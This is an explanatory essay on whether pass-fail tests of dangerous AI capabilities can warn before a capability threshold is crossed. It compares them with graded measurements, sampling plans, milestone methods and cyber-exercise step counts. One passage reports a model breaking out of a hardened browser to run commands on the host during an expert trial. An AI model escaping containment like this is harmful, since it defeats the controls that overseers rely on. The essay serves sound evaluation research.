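# Whether pass-fail acceptance tests can warn before dangerous AI capability thresholds are crossed

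## Acceptance tests, capability thresholds and lead time

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Many of these tests give a yes or no result. If the result is yes, the company needs protections that keep the ability from doing harm. Those protections take time to build, so the company needs the yes before models become dangerous. If it comes on the day they do, the company has no time to prepare.

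The yes-or-no form is much older than AI. It comes from engineering, where it serves a rather different purpose.

### Verdicts and measurements

Engineers call a test of this form an acceptance test. NASA's *SWE-034*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives a typical description. The customer and the development team agree on acceptance criteria while they are planning the project. Later, testers run the software through a written procedure and compare the results with the expected ones. The software passes if the results match or fall within a tolerance that both sides agreed on beforehand. Otherwise the customer can reject it, or accept it on conditions also agreed in advance. An acceptance test therefore has a requirement, a procedure and a pass-or-fail verdict.

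An acceptance test may involve many measurements, even though its verdict is only pass or fail. NASA's examples of criteria include speed, accuracy and throughput. If the requirement is an answer within two seconds, a tester who measured 0.2, 1.9 or 6 seconds would record "pass", "pass" or "fail". The verdict omits the difference between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds, but the customer has little reason to mind, because the product already exists and the remaining decision is whether to accept it.

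The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines measurement in *VIM3 2.1 measurement* as obtaining, by experiment, values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. The definition excludes properties that have no magnitude, such as a person's blood group. It also presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated instrument, and the committee adds that one should first decide how much uncertainty is tolerable and then pick a procedure that stays within it. Someone with two temperature readings from different days can calculate a rate of change and guess at tomorrow's temperature, which two verdicts of "no" would not allow. Results that can take many values, such as a success rate, a count of completed steps or a score, are graded measures, and a verdict often just records whether a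 graded measure reached a chosen cutoff.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing should become a science. This would require theories about the system being tested that yield hypotheses an experiment can refute, instruments that give consistent results, and results that hold outside the laboratory. Researchers would also revise their instruments as their understanding improved. The paper gives the example of early thermometers, which disagreed with one another. This led their makers to look for a reliable liquid, and the work of calibration eventually taught people what temperature is.

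An acceptance test needs almost no theory. Engineers can check that a program answers within two seconds without knowing why it is fast. NASA lets a project review its criteria as it comes to understand the system better, but the aim is still a fair decision about one product. Doing without theory is an advantage when testing an existing product, but a handicap when forecasting what a future model will do, because any claim about next year's model has to rest on some theory that connects it to this year's results. Weidinger and colleagues mostly object that fixed benchmarks predict real-world performance badly, but they also note that early warning has practical value because developers who detect a risk before deployment can mitigate it more thoroughly and at lower cost.

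### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer judges that a model could cause or enable severe harm, and at which safeguards must be in place. These thresholds are central to the safety frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. That condition does not specify how far the tier must be above the model's current level.

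Developers set thresholds by working backwards from harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need for them. OpenAI takes a similar approach and defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of threshold. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing risk, and strong safeguards must be ready before the company deploys it. At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must already be in place during development.

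The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is a current example. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new strategy of attack against a hardened target when a person has supplied only the general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold. The evidence combined benchmark scores with expert-led trials, in one of which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. The designation reduces this evidence to a single yes-or-no result, which on its own doesn't show how far Astra is past the threshold or how close its predecessor had come.

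The first stage of OpenAI's process closely resembles an acceptance test. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that its framework covers, and for each test it has set in advance a level of performance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. In the looser second stage, an internal group of senior staff weighs the test results together with other evidence, can order deeper investigation, and advises the company's leadership. The cybersecurity definition doesn't put numbers on "many" or "hardened", so someone has to judge whether a model meets it. The result is still either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, and this determines what the company must do next.

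A customer wants software to pass its acceptance test, but a model that "passes" a test of dangerous capability is a cause for concern. To avoid confusion, this section uses "alarm" to mean a verdict that the dangerous capability is present.

Whether a test gives timely warning also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, because the techniques keep improving. Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than its own assessors do. The threshold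 concerns what a model can do in capable hands, so if testers get less out of the model than skilled users could, the warning may come too late, and a pass-fail result does not reveal the shortfall.

### Lead time and response time

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds and safeguards as an if-then relationship, in which safeguards must reach a corresponding level if an indicator of risk reaches a certain level. This commitment is useful only if the developer can have those safeguards ready when the indicator reaches that level. Stelling and colleagues point out that capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, so they want developers to build margins into their thresholds and specify safeguards in advance. Their review of twelve frameworks suggests that companies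 rarely specify safeguards in advance and tend to promise only that they will develop them.

A company needs time to build safeguards against a model like Astra, because they are a sizeable engineering project. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists isolated environments for any code the model writes, network controls that keep one compromised component from reaching the internet, and monitoring that begins with detectors running on all the text the model produces. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

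Two durations then matter. The response time is the time a developer needs to put safeguards in place once an alarm has come. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the moment when a model crosses the threshold. If the alarm comes at date *A* and the crossing at date *T*, then

lead time = *T* − *A*,

and the lead time is negative when the alarm comes after the crossing. A warning is useful if

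lead time ≥ response time.

If the alarm comes on 1 January and the model crosses the capability threshold on 1 May, the lead time is four months. Safeguards that take six months to put in place would be ready two months after the crossing.

Because *T* is still in the future when the alarm comes, the lead time is only a forecast at that point and becomes known later. OpenAI relies on such a forecast when it commits to start work on safeguards as soon as a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding. The condition is also too easy to satisfy, because it requires an alarm to be early but not informative. A developer could meet it by declaring an alarm today over every imaginable capability, but would then pay heavily for safeguards against dangers that might be many years off.

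A late alarm is much less bad if the developer can pause and build the safeguards before carrying on, but a pause seems an expensive substitute for lead time, and outsiders cannot count on it. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. But a pause leaves some of the danger in place. A model in development already exists as a file that someone could steal, and it may already be acting inside the company's own systems, which is why Critical safeguards are asked for during development. If outsiders find better elicitation after release, it is too late to postpone the launch. Stopping is also more expensive when competitors carry on, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers hedge their commitments to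 pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

### A running example

A small numerical case makes the problem easier to see. Its numbers are fictional and describe no real model.

Suppose that a new model appears every three months, and that testers try each one many times on a single dangerous task. The capability threshold is success in half of all attempts. Safeguards take six months to build. The models do as follows:

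| Months before the threshold | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8% | 1 to 124 |
| 9 | 2.7% | 1 to 36 |
| 6 | 8.3% | 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 23% | 1 to 3.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a success rate of 23% they are 0.23 / 0.77, or about 0.30. The odds rise by a factor of about 3.3 with each new model, from 0.09 to 0.30 and then to 1. Progress in this example is therefore steady when measured by the odds. The success rate, however, rises by 7.5 percentage points in the first six months and by almost 42 in the next six, so someone who watches only the percentages sees slow progress followed by a rapid rise.

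The example makes several assumptions that favor the testers. Elicitation is perfect, so the rates in the table are the best that anyone could get from each model. Test results are available on the day a model appears. A single task represents the whole threshold, whereas a real definition, such as the one for Critical cybersecurity, covers many systems and two separate routes. The response time is known and fixed, and the odds grow at a constant pace all year. Real developers have none of these advantages, so a method that gives too little notice here is unlikely to do better in practice.

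Safeguards that take six months must be under way by the time the third model in the table appears, though that model succeeds in only about one attempt in twelve. The fourth model still fails more than three times in four, but a developer who waits until then to start is already three months late. Can a developer tell from a pass-fail result on the third model that it is time to start, six months ahead, and what else would the developer need to know?

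## What a pass-fail verdict reveals, and when

The developer in the running example has to start work on safeguards when the third model appears, six months before the capability threshold is crossed. A pass-fail test aimed at the threshold can't prompt the developer to start then, however well people run it, because the problem is in the test's design.

Testers build a pass-fail acceptance test to separate models that have a dangerous capability from models that lack it. If they build it well, every model below the threshold gets the verdict "not found", including both a model that almost never succeeds and one whose successor will be dangerous. If models stay below the threshold for a year, quarterly tests produce four identical verdicts, which don't show whether the models are improving or how fast. The verdict changes only once a model has crossed the threshold, which leaves no lead time.

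Making a pass-fail test more accurate would not help it warn in advance. A test that never erred would raise no alarm until the first model reached the threshold, and would raise one then, so its lead time would be zero. Real tests do err, and an error can either delay the alarm or raise a false one for a model still below the threshold, which happens to be useful as an early warning.

### Twenty attempts and one verdict

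Suppose testers give each model in the example 20 attempts at the dangerous task and raise an alarm if at least 10 succeed. The cutoff matches the capability threshold of one half. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The table applies this formula to the five models, and to a sixth that appears three months after the crossing with odds that have risen by the same factor again.

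| Months before the threshold | Success rate | Chance of an alarm | Chance of no success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 85% |
| 9 | 2.7% | practically 0 | 58% |
| 6 | 8.3% | under 1 in 700,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 59% | practically 0 |
| −3 | 77% | 99.8% | practically 0 |

Work on safeguards should start with the third model, but that model has almost no chance of triggering the alarm. The fourth has a 0.8% chance and the fifth a 59% chance. If the fifth doesn't trigger it, the sixth almost certainly will. The lead time is therefore zero in nearly six cases out of ten and minus three months in about four out of ten, so safeguards would be ready six or nine months after the crossing, respectively.

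The run of earlier verdicts is no more useful than each one alone. A second developer whose models had stopped improving and stayed at 0.8% for good would almost certainly get "not found" on all four tests. The developer in the example, now three months from the threshold, had a 99.2% chance of getting the same four verdicts. An outsider who considered the two situations equally likely before the year of testing should afterwards put the chance of stagnation at only 50.2%.

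More attempts make the verdict more reliable, but not earlier. With 200 attempts and a cutoff of 100, the fourth model's chance of triggering an early warning falls from 0.8% to practically zero. The fifth model, which is exactly at the cutoff, still fails to trigger the alarm almost half the time.

### What a clean result establishes

A developer whose model fails all 20 attempts has learned something, and statistics puts a figure on it. A model with success rate *p* fails every time with probability (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

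(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for side effects that never appear in a small medical trial. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends approximating the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. After a hundred failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

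So a model that failed 20 times out of 20 may have a true success rate of up to 14%. The third model in the example has a rate of 8.3%, and it fails all 20 attempts 18% of the time. Testers would need 35 failures in a row to rule out a rate that high. At the example's pace of progress, a model at 14% would have a successor past the threshold within six months, so even 20 failures out of 20 can't rule out that it is already time to start building safeguards. The 14% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and a model that could never do the task would get the same limit from the same 20 attempts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about medicines, where the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed.

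A verdict of "not found" is much weaker evidence than a result of zero successes, because it covers anything from zero to nine successes. Nine successes in 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 65%, so someone who knows only the verdict can't be confident that the model is below the threshold.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, proposed a remedy for this in a 2024 protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own. It had found that success on a task can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and instructions. It therefore recommended that a developer who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for choosing when to stop. Otherwise, the developer should treat the model as above the threshold. This rightly requires the developer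 to show that the model is below the threshold, and in the example it would make late alarms rare, but it wouldn't produce early ones. The fourth model's true rate is 23%, so with enough repetition its interval would fall entirely below 50%, and the developer would correctly record "not found" three months before the crossing.

None of these limits corrects for poor elicitation. For any trial that reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the questions of how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The calculation behind these limits accounts only for the number of patients or, in an AI test, the number of attempts.

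### How engineers kept the measurements

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The buyer of a batch of parts usually can't test them all, so the buyer tests a sample to decide whether to accept the batch. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for two ways to do this. Under *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an inspector classes each sampled item as good or defective and counts the defective ones. Under *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2022), the inspector measures each sampled item and uses the average and spread of the measurements to estimate how many items in production fall outside the limit.

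Standards Malaysia's *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2007), which reproduces an earlier ISO text, gives an example in which a device must not run hotter than 60 °C. The inspector measures 13 devices from a batch of 100 and gets readings between 49 °C and 59 °C, with an average of 54.6 °C and a standard deviation of 3.33 °C. The average is (60 − 54.6) / 3.33 ≈ 1.62 standard deviations below the limit. The minimum for this batch is 1.405, so the inspector accepts it.

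An inspector who only counted defects would have recorded none, the same result as for a batch that ran at 30 °C. An inspector who measured temperatures would also know how close the devices were to the limit. If the next batches averaged 55 °C and then 56 °C, the measurements would show the rise while every sampled device still passed. With the same spread, the rule would reject the batch at 56 °C, perhaps without a single defective device in the sample. ISO gives this as a reason to measure: "earlier warning can be given if the quality is slipping." Nearly the same words were already in ISO's *Sampling procedures and charts for inspection by variables for percent defective* (1981).

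Measuring also needs fewer items. For the batch of 100 devices, the plan by attributes requires 20 items, while the matching plan by variables requires 13, or 8 if the inspector already knows the spread. The plans give nearly the same protection. The gap in sample size grows when the buyer wants a sharper distinction between good and bad batches. The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* describes a pair of plans that accept 95% of batches with 1% defects but only 10% of batches with 4.6% defects. Counting requires 172 items, while measuring requires 63, or 21 with a known spread.

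The savings depend on the assumption that the measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Without it, the inspector in the temperature example couldn't estimate how many devices exceed 60 °C from a sample in which none did. ISO also restricts the method to a continuing series of batches from one stable production process. AI developers change their process with every model, so they can't be as confident about the next model as a factory can be about its next batch. But for AI too, sorting measurements into good and bad discards the information that shows a drift.

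Engineers who study how long products last face a problem closer to the AI one, because they want to know when a product will fail. Suppose they run 30 lamps for a thousand hours and none burns out. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such lamps might still fail within a thousand hours, but the test provides almost no information about when the rest will fail. Lu and Meeker (1993) developed a method for estimating failure times when a product's wear can be measured. The engineers would measure each lamp's brightness at intervals and define failure as a drop to some fixed level, say half the original brightness. They would then fit a curve to each lamp's decline and calculate when it will reach that level. In the statistical model, every unit's curve has the same general form but its own parameters. Lu and Meeker use simulation to turn the fitted curves into a distribution of failure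 times with a margin of error. The time when a lamp first reaches the failure level corresponds to the date *T* when an AI model crosses the capability threshold.

Lu, Meeker and Escobar (1996), in *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods*, found that measurements of wear predict failure times more precisely than a record of failures alone, except in extreme cases. This holds even though measurement error reduces the precision of the predictions. The comparison assumes that a simple model of wear is correct. Engineers can separately study the physical processes that make lamps dim, but nobody has a comparably well-founded curve for how an AI model's ability to break into computers grows.

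Both groups of engineers kept the pass-fail requirement. The device still has to stay below 60 °C, the inspector still accepts or rejects the batch, and the lamp still counts as failed at a fixed brightness. The information is lost when someone reduces the results to one verdict and keeps only that, not when the requirement is set. In the running example, the developer could leave the capability threshold at one half and the cutoff at 10, and also record how many of the 20 attempts succeeded.

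### Why people still want verdicts

People who favor pass-fail verdicts want a rule that holds even when a company would prefer not to follow it, and they don't usually claim that verdicts forecast well. ARC Evals wanted its protocol to be suitable for commitments. A developer should be able to specify the test ahead of time and judge the result mostly objectively. The outcome should depend as little as possible on the judgment of a small group of people, and an outside evaluator should be able to check it. Factories use pass-fail tests for the same reasons. ANSI, the American standards institute, recommends a numerical limit on defects because it replaces subjective judgment and because supplier and customer can both understand it.

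A graded measure is easier to dispute than a pass-fail verdict. Suppose the third model in the example succeeds in 2 of its 20 attempts, and the developer has promised to begin work on safeguards when the danger is "approaching". Somebody in the company will point out that the model fails nine times in ten. Somebody else will say that the previous model succeeded once in 20 attempts, and that a difference this small is noise and doesn't justify six months of engineering. These objections are honest, and some may be right. But with competitors close behind, the discussion can easily last until the next model arrives. If the developer had instead promised to begin at 10 successes, the tenth success would settle the question.

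ISO acknowledges that inspection by attributes, which classes each item as pass or fail, is "more readily understood and accepted" than inspection by variables, which uses measurements. Its main example of what people find hard to accept is a batch that fails inspection by variables although every item in it is good. The supplier will object, and the inspector will have to justify the decision using standard deviations. An AI developer would have a similar objection, and more legal resources to pursue it, if it had to delay a product over a model that nearly always fails at the dangerous task.

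Tests that people can revise are also open to pressure. ARC Evals expected its own tests to need improvement, and suggested that a developer whose model reaches a level of concern should often pause and build better ones. But it warned that developers would then have strong reasons, and plenty of opportunity, to design the new tests to give the result they wanted. The more steps of interpretation there are between a model's behavior and the company's obligation, the more chances there are to apply that pressure.

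These are good arguments for fixing the rule in advance, but not for discarding the numbers behind the verdict. In the same protocol, ARC Evals prefers a continuous, evenly spaced score to a single indicator, so that people can forecast it and see how close a company is to needing new safeguards. The verdict then comes from comparing the score with a threshold. ARC Evals scored models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. As a very conservative starting point, it judged a score below one hour to mean that substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely, even if the developer scaled the model up fourfold. An auditor can check that rule as easily as any pass-fail test, and an outsider who sees the scores can also tell a model at 50 minutes from one at five minutes.

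A commitment that depends on a forecast is a harder case. A developer could promise to start work on safeguards as soon as a straight line through the log odds of success for its last three models reaches even odds within six months. That promise is precise, and in the running example it would start the work at the third model, exactly on time, provided the testers knew each model's true success rate. But extending the line relies on a theory about how AI models improve, which the company, its regulator and its critics would all have to accept before the first test.

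## Counting partial success on the dangerous task

If the developer in the running example records the number of successes in each set of 20 attempts, typical counts at nine, six and three months before the crossing would be 1, 2 and 5. All three verdicts are still "not found", but the counts are rising, and the developer can extrapolate the trend.

### A line through the log odds

Because the odds in the example grow by a constant factor, their logarithm grows by a constant amount, 0.40 a month, and reaches zero at the capability threshold. The three counts give

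ln(1/19) = −2.94, ln(2/18) = −2.20, ln(5/15) = −1.10.

The best-fitting straight line through these points rises by 0.31 a month and reaches zero 3.8 months after the last test. The actual time is 3 months, so three tests that raised no alarm were enough for a decent forecast.

Some of that is due to chance. With s successes and f failures, the standard error of the log odds is about √(1/s + 1/f). For one success in 20 this is 1.03, and an error of that size makes the estimated odds too high or too low by a factor of almost three. The slope of the line has a standard error of about 0.19, so the developer can't rule out at 95% confidence that progress has stopped.

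The table shows what more attempts would buy, using typical counts for the latest three models at the time of each forecast.

| Forecast made | Attempts per model | Successes | Estimated months left | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before | 20 | 1, 2, 5 | 3.8 | 0.2 to no upper limit |
| 3 months before | 200 | 5, 17, 46 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| 6 months before | 200 | 2, 5, 17 | 6.6 | 3.2 to 23 |
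| 6 months before | 2,000 | 16, 53, 166 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 8.0 |

Ten times as many attempts cut the standard error of the slope to 0.08 and make the forecast usable. But three months' notice is too little if safeguards take six months. Six months before the crossing, 20 attempts per model would typically produce 0, 1 and 2 successes, and the log odds for a model with zero successes are not finite. With 200 attempts per model at that point, the central estimate is good, but the range extends to almost two years. The developer needs about 2,000 attempts per model to get a range narrow enough to plan around.

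Making 2,000 attempts may be affordable for a test that runs entirely on computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models. 2,000 attempts would therefore cost about $170,000. A trial in which novices try to follow a model's advice in a laboratory can't be repeated that many times.

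Earlier warning is even harder to get. Eighteen months before the crossing, a model in the example would succeed about once in 1,300 attempts, so testers would need about 4,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Why success on the whole task can look sudden

Many dangerous tasks have a long series of steps, and failure at any one of them ruins the attempt. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^20.

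| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first ten points of improvement at each step add 11 points to success on the whole task, and the next nine add 70. If the task in the running example had this structure, the five models' success rates at each step would be 79%, 83%, 88%, 93% and 97%. Someone who could measure those rates would see steady progress all year.

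Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) described abilities that seemed absent in small models and appeared once models passed a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the jumps could come from how researchers measured performance. An all-or-nothing score hides partial improvement, and a small test set misses rare successes.

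Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, accepted the point about small test sets but rejected the one about scoring. They argued that people care about exactly correct answers, and that a steady rise in a smoother score doesn't explain the sudden rise in those. This objection matters for dangerous tasks, where much of the harm may come only with the last step. But a smoother score could still be useful for warning, even if it measures nothing harmful, as long as it helps predict success on the whole task.

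Later work found that this is harder than the 2023 argument suggested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely models' scores on individual multiple-choice questions followed the computing power used in training. On a set of science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers scored models by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and it fell further for plain right-or-wrong accuracy. A model answers correctly only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong options also shift as models grow. A smoother score computed from the same options did not restore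 the correlation.

A hacking exercise has no list of wrong options, so this problem mostly disappears there. Forecasts of accuracy have also improved. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a set of small models with 1% of the computing power of two larger ones, and used them to predict the larger models' accuracy. The predictions were within about 2 percentage points on four tasks, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. On one of those others, the smaller target model was predicted to score 51.5% and scored 61.9%. If the task measured a dangerous capability, a forecast that low would delay the warning.

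In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve directly from training compute to accuracy. It predicted the results of training runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 points across twelve benchmarks. However, they fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. In the running example, this rule would discard the first two models and leave the developer with a single data point six months before the crossing. Both teams also trained their models with a common recipe, whereas a company often changes its recipe between models.

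### Measuring very rare successes

Hu and colleagues measured low success rates by making many more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples up to about 100,000 answers to a question, stopping when one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They found that small models which would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and that these rates rose steadily with model size. They used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed in 5.987% of attempts at a set of programming problems. The actual figure was 5.990%. Their forecast for a puzzle about guessing films from emoji was less accurate, at 0.31% against an actual 0.26%.

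These forecasts rest on a formula for the success rate,

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants that the researchers fit to the smaller models. Krajewski and colleagues use the same form with training compute in place of N. It differs from a straight line through the log odds, and in the running example the difference is large. Suppose that model size grows by a constant factor each quarter, and that the developer knows the exact success rates of the first three models. The formula then puts the crossing almost 12 months away, when it is really 6. A developer who trusted it would wait for the fourth model and start three months late. Yet the fitted curve is within half a percentage point of the true rate for all three models, so even 2,000 attempts on each would not reliably show that it was the wrong curve. More attempts reduce the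 noise, but they can't make up for a wrong theory of how the ability grows.

Some abilities also don't follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five, models improved at an accelerating rate, which the formula doesn't allow. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for one task, and that a mechanism that starts out weak but improves quickly can take over. They tested this idea only loosely. Long chains of reasoning don't explain the acceleration, because the researchers proved that if success at each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole chain, which then grows more slowly than the formula predicts. If the idea about mechanisms is right, early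 results might reflect a mechanism that will soon stop mattering, and a forecast based on them would give too late a date.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast whether a model that behaved well in a small test will misbehave once it receives far more requests. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful output. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line relating them to the number of requests, and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of misuse cases.

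This method measures warning in requests rather than months, and it applies to a model that already exists. A developer could learn from it that a new model's safeguards will probably fail somewhere in its first million conversations, but not when a later model will cross a threshold. The estimate also depends on requests after release resembling those in the test, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt.

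### Milestones and partial credit

If a model completes the whole task too rarely to measure its success rate directly, testers can divide the task into parts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind split each task into milestones, started the model at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and ran it ten times from there. Multiplying the success rates for the milestones gives an estimate for the whole task.

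On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed every run. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, report that Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence level, forty straight failures at the whole task would have ruled out only rates above about 9%. The extra precision comes from multiplying the estimates for the four milestones.

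In the running example, milestones would give useful warning from a modest amount of testing. Suppose the task has 20 equally hard, independent steps and the testers try each step 20 times, which is no more work than 20 complete attempts at the task. Six months before the crossing, a line through the three step-level success rates would put the threshold about five months away. The 95% range would be roughly 2 to 14 months, narrower than the range from 200 attempts at the whole task.

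But a model may reach the goal without passing every milestone in order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using 100 complete runs of each. The true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task when success required passing every milestone in order, and for seven when it required only the correct final answer. The milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate, even though the researchers had picked tasks whose steps have a natural order.

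They found a worse bias in another of Phuong and colleagues' methods, in which a human expert picks the most promising of several next moves the model proposes. The calculation gives the model at most half credit for each move, even if the expert always accepts its first proposal. Over 20 moves, a model that needed no help would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

Multiplying milestone success rates also gives too low an estimate when the milestones share a cause of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides whether a model succeeds at both milestones or at neither. If that factor is favorable 10% of the time, the model completes the task 10% of the time, but multiplying the two rates gives 1%. In the running example, an error of that size in the odds equals six months of progress, which is the whole response time.

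Their paper also shows that the risk depends heavily on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. From the record of ten failures at each of four milestones, they calculated how many tries a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone separately. The answer is 185 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

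A count of completed steps can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 19 steps and 1% of the time at the last. It completes 17.2 steps on average but finishes the task in only 0.8% of attempts, like the first model in the running example. If later models improve only at the last step, success on the whole task can reach 50% while the average count rises to just 17.7. A developer watching the count would see almost no change all year. Testers could find where the change was happening by recording the success rate at each step separately.

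### Step counts in cyber exercises

AISI has the longest public series of step counts for a dangerous capability. Its exercise "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps.

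A straight line through those two averages would reach 32 steps four years later, and a constant percentage growth rate would reach it in about one year. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the exercise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasts, because a first completion requires only one good run and AISI also allowed models up to 100 million tokens. The best run was a better guide than the average. Still, a company that planned around either forecast would have prepared far too late. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

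Any such trend depends on the token budget. AISI explains in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Counts are comparable over time only if the budget stays the same, but a fixed budget increasingly understates what new models can do, because they benefit most from extra tokens, according to AISI.

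A stalled count is also hard to interpret. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI could not tell from the counts whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The next model might gain a missing skill and complete many more steps at once, while weak planning would probably keep causing problems later in the attack.

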